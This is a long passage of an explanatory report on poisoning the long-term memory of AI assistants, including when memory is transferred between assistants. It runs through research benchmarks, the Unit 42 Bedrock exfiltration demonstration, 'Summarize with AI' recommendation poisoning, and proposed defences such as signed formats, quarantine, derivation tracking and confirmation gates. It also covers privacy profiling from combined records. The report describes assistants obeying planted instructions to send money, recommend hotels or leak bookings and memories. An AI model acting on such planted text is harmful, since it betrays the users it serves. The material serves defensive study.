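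Another method, spotlighting, wraps outside text in markers that label it as untrusted. DeepSeek V4 Pro still stored 68.2% of the planted entries about answers when spotlighting was combined with the simple instruction. The adapted attack imitated the markers, which made it unclear where the untrusted text ended. None of the four prompt-based defences protected all six models.

Scanning looks more promising. A separate model can search each document for planted instructions and remove them before the assistant reads it. The best scanner in the study scored above 0.96 at locating them. The researchers didn't test whether users would catch planted entries by reviewing their saved memory, which Anthropic and Google both rely on users to do.

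### How long a planted entry keeps working

Pulipaka and colleagues followed each entry into one later conversation, but Mara might use an assistant for years. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) follows a single planted instruction through long series of tasks. Its benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks from office work, travel, banking and Slack. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one of these domains. Another 31 mix the four, and the last 31 add a long, harmless chat history before the mixed tasks.

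The main tests paired an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five open-source memory systems. Hostile text appeared once, in a tool result in the first task. Every later task started with a fresh context, so the text could influence the agent only through memory. The attacker's goals included getting the agent to send $10 to a particular account and to recommend a particular hotel.

In the table, "Sequences affected" is the share of sequences in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once after the first task. The other columns give the share of all later tasks in which it did so. The single-domain figures are for hostile text that the researchers had optimised for each memory system.

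| Memory system | One domain: sequences affected | One domain: later tasks | Mixed domains: later tasks | Mixed domains after a long history: later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 71.0% | 44.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 30.1% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 50.5% | 46.3% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 39.8% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 66.7% | 29.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

Without optimisation, the attack affected between 14.5% and 45.7% of the single-domain sequences, so even plain hostile text had some effect on every system.

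The five systems differ mostly in what happens after the hostile text is stored. Four of them stored at least part of it in more than 95% of single-domain runs. A-MEM searches whole session notes and retrieved hostile content for 93.4% of later tasks. Graphiti also keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, and it retrieved hostile content for only 30.6% of tasks. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti's stored record contained the hostile text word for word, but the facts returned to the agent did not. Graphiti's store can therefore hold hostile text that its search doesn't return, and an export of the full records would copy that text too.

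The attack also affected tasks outside the domain it was written for, though less often. In the mixed sequences, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 10.9% to 38.1% of later tasks within the target domain and in 0% to 6.4% of those outside it. Only Graphiti showed no effect outside the domain. For most systems, the effect faded as the agent completed more tasks. Letta was the exception, still at around 15% after more than 30 tasks, probably because it supplies a core block of memory to the agent every time.

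Planted content can also multiply. When an agent acts on a planted instruction, the memory system may record the action in a new entry that contains the same hostile content. In the single-domain test of A-MEM with optimised text, 62.8% of the retrievals that contained hostile content included at least one such entry. Yang and colleagues suggest that several of these entries can make the instruction look like an established practice. If Mara's old assistant had already sent two invoices to the false address, her memory might contain a record of both, and deleting the original entry would leave those records in place.

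Loading an average of 48 ordinary conversations into memory before the first task weakened the attack for every system. Letta's rate fell from 14.3% to zero, and the rates of the other four fell by between a third and three fifths. The harmless entries compete with the planted one for retrieval. This is only partly reassuring for people with years of stored conversations, because with Memora the agent still carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45.2% of the sequences.

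### Attempts and demonstrations outside the laboratory

The best evidence that people try this in practice comes from advertising. Microsoft's *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (February 2026) describes links to AI assistants that the company's security researchers saw in email traffic. Over 60 days, they found 31 companies using a total of 50 distinct prompts to try to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The companies were all real businesses, not criminal groups. They worked in finance, health, legal services and other fields, and one was a security vendor.

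Most of the links sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning and traced it to freely available tools, including a software package named CiteMET. The person behind CiteMET replied that the word "remember" was never intended to be coercive (de Wet, 2026, *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild could swing enterprise cloud*). Whatever the intention, someone who clicks a button for a summary hasn't agreed to change what the assistant remembers.

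With these links, labeling text by the channel it arrives through can misidentify who wrote it. The advertiser's words reach the assistant through the box where the user types, so an application could easily record them as the user's own.

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many assistants stored the entries or whether anyone made a worse decision because of them. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. It also found that success varied between assistants and over time, and that its own Copilot no longer showed several previously reported behaviours.

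Security researchers have demonstrated more serious attacks. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant with Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. The assistant could book trips and read web pages, and it kept a summary of each session as memory.

In the attack, an attacker persuaded the user to give the assistant a link to a page with invisible instructions. The assistant read the page and answered normally, because the instructions were aimed at the model that later summarised the session. That model copied them into the summary, which the service inserted into the assistant's instructions at the start of every new session. When the user came back several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server, with no sign of this on the screen.

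Unit 42 ran its demonstration with Amazon's optional protections switched off. Amazon answered that its guardrail against prompt attacks provides effective protection, and Unit 42 agreed that the built-in protections can stop this particular attack. The demonstration therefore shows what can happen to an agent whose developer hasn't enabled those protections, but not how many deployed agents run without them.

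Researchers have shown similar weaknesses in consumer products. In 2024, *ChatGPT*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, described how untrusted content could make ChatGPT save memories. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and didn't treat it as a security vulnerability. In 2025, the same blog's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* described a way to plant long-term memories in Gemini.

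Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, a 2025 security advisory, described placing hostile text in the comment sections of news sites and blogs, so attackers don't necessarily need their own website. ChatGPT browses with a separate model that can't see the user's memories, presumably to contain such attacks. Tenable's researchers could still plant memories that caused ChatGPT to leak the user's other memories. The advisory listed the flaw as unpatched.

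The evidence of harm therefore consists of demonstrations by researchers and commercial attempts whose effects nobody has measured. None of these reports identifies a real user who lost money or data. Such attacks may be rare, but victims would also have difficulty noticing them, because someone who receives a biased recommendation has little reason to suspect a button they clicked weeks earlier.

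### When the entry reaches a new assistant

A transfer adds two stages to the attack. The source assistant has to include the planted entry in its export, and the receiving assistant has to store it:

P(success after transfer) = P(written) × P(exported) × P(imported) × P(retrieved) × P(acted on)

Each rate again applies only to cases that passed the earlier stages. The first two rates depend on the source assistant and the last three on the receiving one. A limited search in December 2026 found no direct security test of Anthropic's or Google's import tool, so the rates for export and import are unknown. They are probably high, because the import prompt Willison quoted asks for every stored entry and the receiving assistant is meant to save what the user pastes.

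The prompt-based defences would do little at this point. The rule that worked best for Pulipaka and colleagues allows a save if the user's own message asks for one, and an import is such a request. A document scanner looks for text that tries to manipulate the assistant, but that text is still on the web page, and the imported memory is an ordinary sentence about where Mara's invoices go.

This matters most when someone moves from a vulnerable assistant to a more careful one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the planted entries about actions when it read the hostile documents itself, but once such an entry was in its memory, the model followed it in 60% of related tasks. Its main defense was keeping hostile entries out of memory, and an import bypasses that defense.

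Suppose the source assistant behaves like GPT-5.5, the receiving assistant behaves like Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the transfer preserves every entry. Multiplying the rates from the separate tests (0.915 × 0.94 × 0.60) gives a rough estimate that the attack would succeed in about 52% of related tasks. The same method gives less than 4% if Claude reads the documents itself. Nobody has measured the 52% rate directly, and a real transfer would lose or reword some entries. Claude might also treat imported entries differently from its own.

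The method of transfer probably also changes the risk. If Mara pastes 40 entries into a new account, the assistant has few other entries to retrieve instead of the planted address, and if it puts all its memories into every conversation, it will always include the address. Uploading years of chats would add the kind of competing material that weakened the attack in MemoryDojo. But if those chats contained the text of the bookkeeping page, the new assistant could also read the original hidden instruction and be exposed to the attack again.

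Attackers could also exploit the import procedure. Microsoft warns users not to paste prompts from untrusted sources, because such prompts can contain commands that alter memory. Import tools require people to paste a long prompt, so a fake guide to switching assistants could supply a version with an extra entry hidden among the instructions. This evidence includes no report of such a scam, but it would need no technical skill.

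A transfer can also end an attack if Mara spots the address in the pasted list. The new assistant may also lack access to her email, or ask for confirmation before sending anything.

The published rates may also be out of date. The newest models in the two studies are GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash. The search found no comparable tests of GPT-6 or Gemini 4, but it was too limited to show that none exist. Newer models may well store fewer planted entries, which would help users who start with an empty memory but wouldn't remove the planted entries that older models have already stored.

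### One entry and several agents

A planted entry in a shared memory store can reach another assistant without being exported. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of spread in groups of eight agents that worked on tasks together over three rounds, with some memories private to one agent and others shared.

The attacker in this August 2026 study had much more power than someone who writes a web page. The attacker controlled three of the eight agents and could put hostile entries directly into any store those agents could reach. The results can't be used to estimate the risk from one bad page, but they show what can happen once a hostile entry is in a shared store.

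Xiong and colleagues counted how often the other five agents retrieved a poisoned entry and then failed the task. Without any defence, this happened in 20.6% to 51.4% of their final outputs with the model Qwen3.5 and in 28.7% to 84.4% with Gemma 4, depending on the benchmark and attack. Some of those outputs would probably have failed anyway, so the figures overstate the damage the entries caused.

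An agent can write an entry that another agent retrieves later without the two ever exchanging a message, so monitoring messages between agents isn't enough to stop planted instructions from spreading. The researchers' own defence, MAPLE-Guard, therefore checks entries when an agent writes or retrieves them, when they move from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses them.

In a test with long user histories, removing the check between private and shared memory from the full defence had a larger effect than removing any other single check. The damage rate rose from 0.9% to 14.5%, and the share of tasks completed successfully fell from 73.6% to 60.0%. In a separate test with simulated applications, filtering entries only at retrieval gave a damage rate of 21.6%, compared with 0.1% for the full defence.

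In these tests, the full defence used feedback based on the correct answers to learn which entries to distrust. A real assistant wouldn't have that feedback, and without it the damage rate in the simulated applications rose to 16.3%. The defence also relies on nobody being able to forge the records of where entries came from. In one test with Gemma 4, the damage rate was still 56.1% with the defence in place.

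A store could keep new entries private to the application that wrote them until they pass a check or Mara confirms them, but the shared memory would then update more slowly.

Such a check works only if applications can't bypass it. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, Unit 42 found in April 2026 that a starter toolkit for Amazon's agent platform created overly broad permissions by default, which let any agent read and poison the memory of every other agent in the same account. Amazon's cloud division replied that developers should never use these default permissions in production.

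## Signed formats, limited access and checks on arrival

A new assistant can verify almost nothing in a pasted summary, so several developers have proposed replacing it with a structured file that records where each entry came from. Microsoft's *Guarding AI Memory* (June 2026) notes that memory makes an assistant more useful but also increases its attack surface. According to a summary by Aviatrix, a cloud security company, the guidance recommends defences at four layers: storage, retrieval, the model's interaction with memory, and user control. A transfer also needs checks before the memory leaves the old assistant and when it reaches the new one.

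### A signed package

Ravindran (2026), in *Portable Agent Memory*, proposes an open format for moving memory between agents. It sorts entries into five kinds.

| Kind | What it holds | Example for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Events and interactions, in order of time | She asked for a summary of the bookkeeping page |
| Semantic | Facts, each with a confidence score | Her invoices go to a certain address |
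| Procedural | Learned skills and routines | The steps she follows for a packaging brief |
| Working | Current goals and unfinished tasks | A presentation that she is still drafting |
| Identity | Preferences, style and standing policies | British English, no bullet points |

The software gives each entry an identifier, which it computes with a hash function. Such a function turns a text into a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character:

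id(e) = H(content of e, identifiers of e's parents, time, version)

H is the hash function, and the parents of *e* are the entries from which *e* is derived. Suppose Mara's old assistant had stored the bookkeeping page as an event and derived the invoice address from it. The address entry would then contain the page entry's identifier, and any later change to the page entry would break the link. The linked entries form a provenance graph, which lets a reader trace a fact back to the events it came from. The person who runs the agent then signs a hash of the whole collection with a private key.

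The receiving software recomputes every identifier, looks for missing parents and circular links, and checks the signature with the matching public key. In Ravindran's tests, these checks detected all 1,000 altered fields and all 500 altered parent links. Hash functions are designed to detect such changes, so the result mainly confirms that the code works. It does not show whether the entries were true before anyone signed them.

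### What a signature leaves open

*The ApertoMemory Format* (Ferro, 2026) adds encryption. Software on the user's device signs each entry and then encrypts it, so a storage company can see the number and sizes of entries but not their content or author.

The receiving software decides how far to trust an entry based on which key verifies its signature. The user's own key gives the level "self", a key the user has accepted gives "trusted", and anything else is "unverified". Entries also contain a field for a trust level, but the software must not rely on it. Ferro introduced these rules after finding that the first version of the format let someone sign with their own key while claiming to be the user.

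Even the corrected format could give Mara's invoice address the highest level of trust, "self". If her memory software had stored the address as an ordinary entry and signed it with her key, the signature would be valid and the entry would get that level. The format forbids software to treat entries below "self" as instructions, but that rule wouldn't cover the planted address. The draft doesn't address consolidation, the step in which the planted address was attributed to Mara.

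In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) show the same gap in a simulation with scripted attacks. They compared an undefended agent, an agent that checks signatures, and their own system, which also tracks what each entry derives from.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | Signatures and derivation tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider adds an entry without a registered key | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
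| Hostile content arrives through a permitted channel, and the agent signs it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| The agent summarises hostile content and signs its own summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Mara's address belongs in the last row. The table shows which attacks each mechanism can stop, but it can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed in practice, because the runs follow a fixed script.

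Re-signing is also a problem, because a company that signs somebody else's entry becomes its signer without being its author. Ferro then requires a custody record, which permanently bars the entry from the level "self". The record can name the original author only if the software could verify the original signature. A pasted summary has no signature, so the same rule would leave all 40 of Mara's entries "unverified", including the one about the cello.

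### Three proposals and no adopted standard

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) addresses incompatibility between memory products. A developer who moves an agent from one product to another currently has to write a converter and may lose some fields. memorywire defines five common operations (remember, recall, forget, merge and expire) and lets each entry carry a source, a confidence score and an expiry date. It also defines four types of memory, including an emotional type with the example "Alice expressed anxiety when discussing flights". Recording Mara's nerves before meetings in this way would be more accurate than recording a disorder, but it would also make information about her emotions easier to search and transfer.

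Munirathinam ran 16 compatibility tests on each of five memory products. Of the 80 tests, 68 passed and 12 were skipped because of known limitations. One limitation that matters to users is that the memory product Cognee doesn't return a lasting identifier for each new entry, so memorywire can't delete a particular entry from it.

| Format | Main protection | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Portable Agent Memory | Linked hashes, one signature for the collection, access tokens | A researcher's proposal from May 2026, with a Python toolkit |
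| ApertoMemory | A signature and encryption for each entry | An internet draft of July 2026, with Python and TypeScript software |
| memorywire | A source field and optional human approval | A version 0 draft that may still change incompatibly, with Python software |

An internet draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that develops internet standards. It is valid for at most six months and is meant to be cited only as "work in progress". Ferro's July revision expires on 23 January 2027. Its intended status is "Experimental", so it wouldn't become an internet standard even if the IETF published it. Munirathinam plans to submit memorywire to the IETF and to propose it as an extension of the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's and Google's import tools work with pasted text or ordinary data exports instead.

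### Sending only part of the memory

Mara limits what she shares in a pasted summary by deleting lines. Ravindran's format uses capability tokens, which are signed permissions that specify which agent may use the token, which entries it covers, what the agent may do with them, and when the permission ends. A token can cover individual entries, a whole kind of memory, or every entry with a certain tag. The possible permissions are reading, writing, deriving new entries, redacting, exporting, and loading entries into an agent's context.

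Mara could therefore let her bookkeeping application read entries tagged "invoices" until the end of the year, but not export them. The token limits which entries the application receives, but the export ban works only if the application complies with it, because software that has read a text can copy it. A token also names its recipient but does not prove the recipient's identity, which requires separate proof.

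ApertoMemory divides memory into sections, each with its own encryption key. Even a malicious application can't read a section without its key. Each key opens a whole section, though, so Mara would have to sort her entries carefully. The assistant must also decrypt whatever it uses, and Ferro states that the format doesn't protect users from the assistant. If Mara loses her passphrase and has no recovery code, she loses the memory too.

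Proving where an entry came from can require disclosing more data. When Ravindran's software exports part of the provenance graph, it includes every ancestor of the selected entries so that the recipient can check the links. If Mara wanted to show that her supposed anxiety disorder was only a model's inference, the export would include the questions about sleep and a racing heart that led to the inference. The format allows redaction, which replaces an entry's content with a placeholder, but the paper doesn't explain how a recipient would then verify a hash that depends on the missing content.

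### Rebuilding the memory

When a package arrives, Ravindran's software rebuilds the memory in seven steps:

1. It verifies the hashes and the signature.
2. It removes entries that the token doesn't cover.
3. It ranks the rest by relevance to the current task.
4. It compresses them to fit the space available.
5. It formats them for the new model.
6. It marks them as data and disables text that resembles a command.
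7. It places them in the model's context.

The default ranking is a weighted sum:

relevance = 0.2 × recency + 0.3 × salience + 0.4 × similarity to the task + 0.1 × closeness to the original event

Entries that score at least 0.7 stay verbatim. The software summarises those between 0.3 and 0.7 and drops the rest. Compression happens after verification, so the model may read text that differs from what was signed. The current toolkit limits this risk by selecting representative entries instead of writing new summaries, but Ravindran suggests letting the receiving model write them in future. That would bring back the kind of rewriting that removed the source of Mara's address.

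Ravindran tested whether a second model could continue the first one's work on 50 tasks in coding, question answering and planning. The score divides the second model's success rate after the transfer by the first model's success rate before it, so 1.0 means the success rate did not change. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 with transferred memory and from 0.28 to 0.45 without it. Question answering scored highest and planning lowest.

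The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, and Ravindran describes the results as preliminary. They show that transferred memory is better than none, but the comparison was an easy one because it didn't include a pasted summary, which is what people use now.

The security test has a similar weakness. The filters stopped all 200 attack texts, which imitated system messages, told the model to ignore its instructions, tried to break out of the data markers or disguised such commands. Like Xu and colleagues' prompt filter, these filters would miss the plain sentence about Mara's invoices. A further check, which rejects commands among facts, would also miss it.

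### Quarantine and review

Since automatic filters can't recognise such an entry, the new assistant could quarantine the whole import and retrieve nothing from it until Mara or a further check releases it. memorywire similarly lets an application mark a new entry as needing approval, which hides it from searches until a reviewer accepts it. The reviewer sees how the entry would change the existing memory. This protection is off by default, and Munirathinam acknowledges that memorywire can't distinguish a real fact from a planted one.

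An optional feature learns from the reviewer's decisions and then approves similar entries automatically. This saves work in daily use but is risky during an import, because Mara would probably approve dozens of harmless entries before reaching the false one.

Ferro's import rules mainly protect the existing memory from damage. The software must finish its checks before it writes anything, and it may not replace the user's identity or keys. A single corrupt entry must not block the others. When an assistant later loads the memory, the software must report how many entries it withheld, since the user can't otherwise tell whether missing entries were withheld or deleted. These rules cover only a user's own encrypted store. The current draft doesn't allow imports from a store with a different identity, so both of Mara's assistants would have to use the same identity.

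Some hostile entries will get through, so it matters how easily a user can remove them later. Munirathinam planted 30 hostile entries in a memory store and compared seven ways of cleaning it. Methods scored higher for removing hostile entries, keeping useful ones and preventing the hostile ones from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, at 0.64 out of 1, while scanning for suspicious content scored 0.036. Munirathinam built both the format and the benchmark, so these figures need independent confirmation.

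No automatic method could remove a hostile instruction embedded in a genuine entry without also deleting useful entries. If consolidation had merged the planted address with Mara's real habit of invoicing on the first of the month, deleting the entry would also delete the record of her habit. The memorywire recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to examine.

These results support labelling every imported entry with the transfer it arrived in. Mara could then undo the whole import if she discovered the false address months later, though she would lose the genuine entries too. She would also need derivation links to find any entries the assistant had since based on the imported ones.

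### Derivation tracking

MemLineage, the system that stopped all three scripted attacks, records these links and uses them to restrict actions. Each entry has a risk level: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted ones and 3 for external. A new entry takes the highest level among the parents that clearly influenced it:

risk(c) = max { risk(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

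Here *c* is the new entry and *p* is a parent. The weight *w*, usually between 0 and 1, estimates how strongly the parent influenced the new entry, and τ is the threshold for counting that influence. As with Xu and colleagues' rule on authority, rewriting an external text doesn't make it trustworthy. Ouyang and Hou prove that the warning persists through any number of rewrites as long as the weight of every link stays above τ.

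That condition can fail. In one of their examples, a model estimates the first link at 0.9, and each later estimate is 30% lower than the one before. The fifth link is then

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

With a threshold of 0.3, the system ignores this link. If an entry has no other strong parent, the system treats it as trusted by default. If the assistant never records the parent, the entry is treated as trusted immediately. Giving every retrieved entry a weight of 1 avoids the falling estimates, but the system will then treat some harmless entries as untrusted.

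The default setting suits pasted memory poorly because all the parents are missing. Ouyang and Hou also describe a strict setting that blocks sensitive actions based on entries without parents. It would stop an assistant from emailing an invoice to the planted address, but Mara would also have to confirm a genuine reminder she had entered directly before the assistant could act on it.

The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the model, the host software or the signing keys. The tests with live models are small. One used six pairs of banking tasks and attacks, with an agent that the researchers had deliberately made gullible. All six attacks succeeded both with no defence and with signatures alone, and none succeeded with MemLineage.

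MemLineage's effect on usefulness depended on what it did after blocking an action. The agent completed two of the six user tasks without any defence, two when MemLineage only blocked the action, and four when it replaced the attacker's value with one from a trusted bill. The benchmark specified which bill to trust, whereas a real assistant would have to get that information from a bank or an accounting program.

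A cruder defence blocks every sensitive action whenever untrusted text is in the model's context. In a scripted test with 13 legitimate actions, it allowed none. A defence that checked each value's source allowed nine and still blocked all the attackers' values.

### Confirmation before use

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) avoids having to estimate influence by giving untrusted memory to a separate model that can read it but can't use tools. The main model plans and acts but can't read untrusted entries until someone approves them.

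If Mara asked such an assistant to send an invoice, the reading model would find the address and pass the main model a reference to it instead of the text. The main model could use that reference to propose an email to the address. Before the email is sent, a confirmation gate would display the exact address, its source and Mara's original request, and Mara or another model would approve or reject the email.

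The researchers prove two guarantees and have checked the core of both proofs with the proof assistant Lean. The first is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something approved for that tool. The second concerns hidden influence. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting point, user input and random choices but different untrusted memories:

D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) ⟹ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

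D is everything the gate displays plus the decisions made there, and B is the main model's behaviour. If D is the same in two cases, B is too, so unapproved memory can affect the main model only through what the gate displays.

Both guarantees depend on correct source labels, stored entries that nobody can alter, and an accurate display. They also rely on every approval being correct, but an approved value can be false. Approval also lasts, so once Mara had approved the address for email, the assistant could use it in later emails for any purpose without asking again.

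Like Zhan and colleagues' labelling policy, PerMIT treats anything a user types as trusted. All 40 entries in Mara's pasted list would therefore bypass the gate unless developers classified imports as outside content.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a hostile email plants a memory that later makes an assistant send private information to an attacker. The table gives the ranges for four main models. The usefulness score combines seven abilities and drops to zero if any one of them fails completely.

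| Who decides at the gate | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness, out of 100 | Requests wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated user who is always right | 0% | 86–96 | 0% |
| The assistant's own model | 0% | 79–90 | 9–14% |
| One of two small Qwen models | 0% | 50–80 | 8–32% |

When the gate approved everything, between 0% and 10% of attacks succeeded, so separating the two models already provided much of the protection. With only 20 attack cases per set-up, a result of zero doesn't rule out occasional failures. The tests used a simulated user at the gate, and real people will make mistakes that the simulated user doesn't.

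A stricter policy in the same benchmark blocks outgoing messages after the assistant has read untrusted content. It scored zero for usefulness with every model and still let through 10% of attacks in two set-ups with GLM-5. Jiang and colleagues traced these failures to a programming error. The email search recorded untrusted content in one place, while the check on outgoing messages looked for it in another.

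PerMIT also lets users share their approvals. In one experiment, an entry became available to everyone without further checks after ten approvals, and none of 12 planted texts reached that status. Sharing approvals could work for general knowledge, such as how to complete a tax form, but it can't help much with personal memory, because other users don't know where Mara's invoices should go.

Her accounting records would be a better reference. Microsoft's October 2026 developer article *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* treats revalidation as separate from retrieval and considers which source is authoritative. With this design, the assistant could compare the remembered address with the accounting records before sending an invoice.

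### Mara's four entries on arrival

Suppose Mara's new assistant combines these safeguards. It quarantines the 40 pasted entries and scans them for hostile instructions, then asks her to review them. It labels the ones she keeps as imported and of unknown origin, unless she supplies a source. It also requires her to confirm the exact recipient before it sends anything.

| Entry | Scan in quarantine | Mara's review | New label | Limit on actions |
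|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice address | Passes | Caught if she checks the address | Marks the origin as unknown | Stops the email until she confirms the recipient |
| Anxiety disorder | Passes | Probably caught | Can mark it as an inference | No effect on ordinary answers |
| Sister's divorce | Passes | Caught if she remembers the promise of confidence | Doesn't show that it is confidential | No effect on ordinary answers |
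| Unreleased product | Passes | Probably passes | Can mark it as Mara's own statement | No effect on ordinary answers |

The limit on actions is the most dependable protection against the wrong invoice address, because it works even if Mara misses the entry during her review. She still has to notice the error when the assistant asks her to confirm the address. Showing the source as "imported, origin unknown" gives her a reason to check it carefully.

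Review works better for the anxiety entry, since Mara knows that no doctor has diagnosed her with a disorder. If she misses the entry, the limit on actions won't help, because the assistant could mention anxiety in its advice or adjust its tone without using any tool that requires confirmation. A label identifying the entry as a model's guess would at least give the assistant a reason to be cautious.

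The entry about her sister's divorce is harder to catch because it is true. Mara may recognise it and keep it without remembering that her sister spoke in confidence. A scanner that also looked for personal details about other people could flag it for her.

The entry about the unreleased product is likely to pass every check. Mara supplied the information herself, it is accurate, and it helps the assistant with her work. Its signature would be valid, and a complete provenance graph would trace it to her words. She could tag the entry as confidential and exclude it from the export, but she would have to think of this before the transfer. Once the file arrives, the new company has the information, even if Mara deletes the entry during her review.

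## What combined memory reveals about a person

A new company can learn more about Mara than she meant to share, even from a memory file without errors or planted entries. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer or predict things about a person, and an assistant's memory contains a lot of data useful for it.

Mara provides some of the material herself, such as that she is learning the cello. The assistant infers other entries, such as the anxiety disorder. Further inferences require records from several applications. Suppose her calendar blocks out an hour every Thursday, her maps application shows a weekly trip to one street, and her bank statements list payments to a clinic there. None of these records mentions therapy, but a model that reads all three could conclude that Mara sees a therapist. It can draw that conclusion whenever the records are in its context, without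 storing it, so she might never find it in a list of her memories.

New America's *AI Agents and Memory* warns that an agent could infer a health condition from a calendar entry and pass that inference to an unrelated tool. The example is hypothetical, but there is good evidence that assistants keep a lot of personal material.

### What assistants store

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied the memories ChatGPT had stored about its users. They recruited 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States, who requested their ChatGPT data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, and donated it. The data from 65 of them contained memory entries, 2,050 in total.

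ChatGPT created 96% of the memory entries without an explicit request to remember something. The researchers searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed a few requests that were worded differently.

| Content | Share of entries | Share of the 65 users with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data, such as health, beliefs or sexual orientation | 7% | 54% |
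| Psychological content, such as desires, intentions or emotions | 52% | 97% |

Health made up 61% of the special-category entries. Among the psychological ones, 73% recorded something the user wanted. One entry described a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions.

GPT-4o labelled the entries, and its labels for personal data matched those of human annotators only 73% of the time. The 28% figure is also lower than it would be under the GDPR, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. That definition would cover almost every entry tied to an account. The figure is better read as the share of entries with an obvious personal detail, such as a name or a job.

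GPT-4o rated 77% of the memory entries as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one participant asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That guess is harmless, but the same kind of inference could lead it to record an anxiety disorder for someone who only asked about a racing heart.

A new assistant that receives a full archive could store more than the old one did. Dash and colleagues built imitations of ChatGPT's memory writer and ran them on messages from which ChatGPT had mostly saved nothing. The imitations produced a lot of new information, and the share of entries with sensitive content rose from 28% to 32–35%.

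Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, compared several assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people with about 83 attributes each, mentioned these attributes in ordinary conversations, and then deleted the chat history to see what remained in persistent memory. ChatGPT had stored 80.7% of the attributes, Copilot 39.8%, Gemini 33.7% and Claude 31.3%. Claude kept every financial attribute, so storing less overall didn't always mean storing less sensitive material. The comparison is rough because the study used only two invented people and free accounts.

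When the researchers pasted in documents that contained phrases such as "remember this", Copilot's share rose to 65.1% and Claude's to 47.0%. Claude had previously stored no identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, but now it stored half of them. An import is also pasted text that the assistant has been told to save, so it may likewise lead an assistant to store details it would usually leave out.

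### How a few ordinary facts narrow a population

Facts that aren't sensitive can still single someone out. If attributes are independent, meaning that having one doesn't make another more or less likely, the expected number of people who have all of them is

expected matches = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

N is the size of the population, and each p is the share of people with one attribute. Suppose Mara is in her thirties and lives in a city of one million people. The shares below are invented.

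| Attribute added | Share of the population | Expected number of people left |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in her thirties | 10% | 100,000 |
| Works as a designer | 1% | 1,000 |
| Freelances on the side | 4% | 40 |
| Is learning the cello | 0.25% | 0.1 |

Mara fits the description, so a result of 0.1 means there is roughly a one in ten chance that anyone else in the city does too. A company that found a match would conclude that it had almost certainly found her.

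But the attributes probably aren't independent. Designers may frelance far more often than other people, and their hobbies may differ too. The correct calculation uses the share of people with each attribute among those who already have the previous ones. If 30% of the 1,000 designers freelance and 1% of those are learning the cello, the result is

1,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 3

Three women now fit the description, so a company that picked one at random would be wrong two times in three. Attributes can also exclude each other, which makes the simple product too high. If one entry is false, the company may rule out Mara.

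This calculation matters for applications that receive a few entries without her name. Her assistant's provider doesn't need it because it has her account details. A bookkeeping application may record that she freelances, a music application that she plays the cello, and a work assistant that she is a designer. Each of these facts alone fits at least 2,500 people in the city. A shared memory store combines them, and even if three people still match, her neighbourhood might be enough to identify her.

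### Sensitive facts spread across several records

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants reveal facts that can be learned only by combining records. Its benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented histories. In one, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. A third conversation includes a public directory, which shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The assistant later gets an ordinary task that doesn't require information about the counselling, such as writing a packing list for the appointment.

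Six memory systems supplied records to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model instructed not to volunteer unnecessary private facts. A case counted as a disclosure when at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, place and date. Disclosures occurred in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases when the model received retrieved memories, and in 22.9% when it received the full conversations. At least for this model, uploading an archive of full conversations would be riskier than uploading a store of selected memories.

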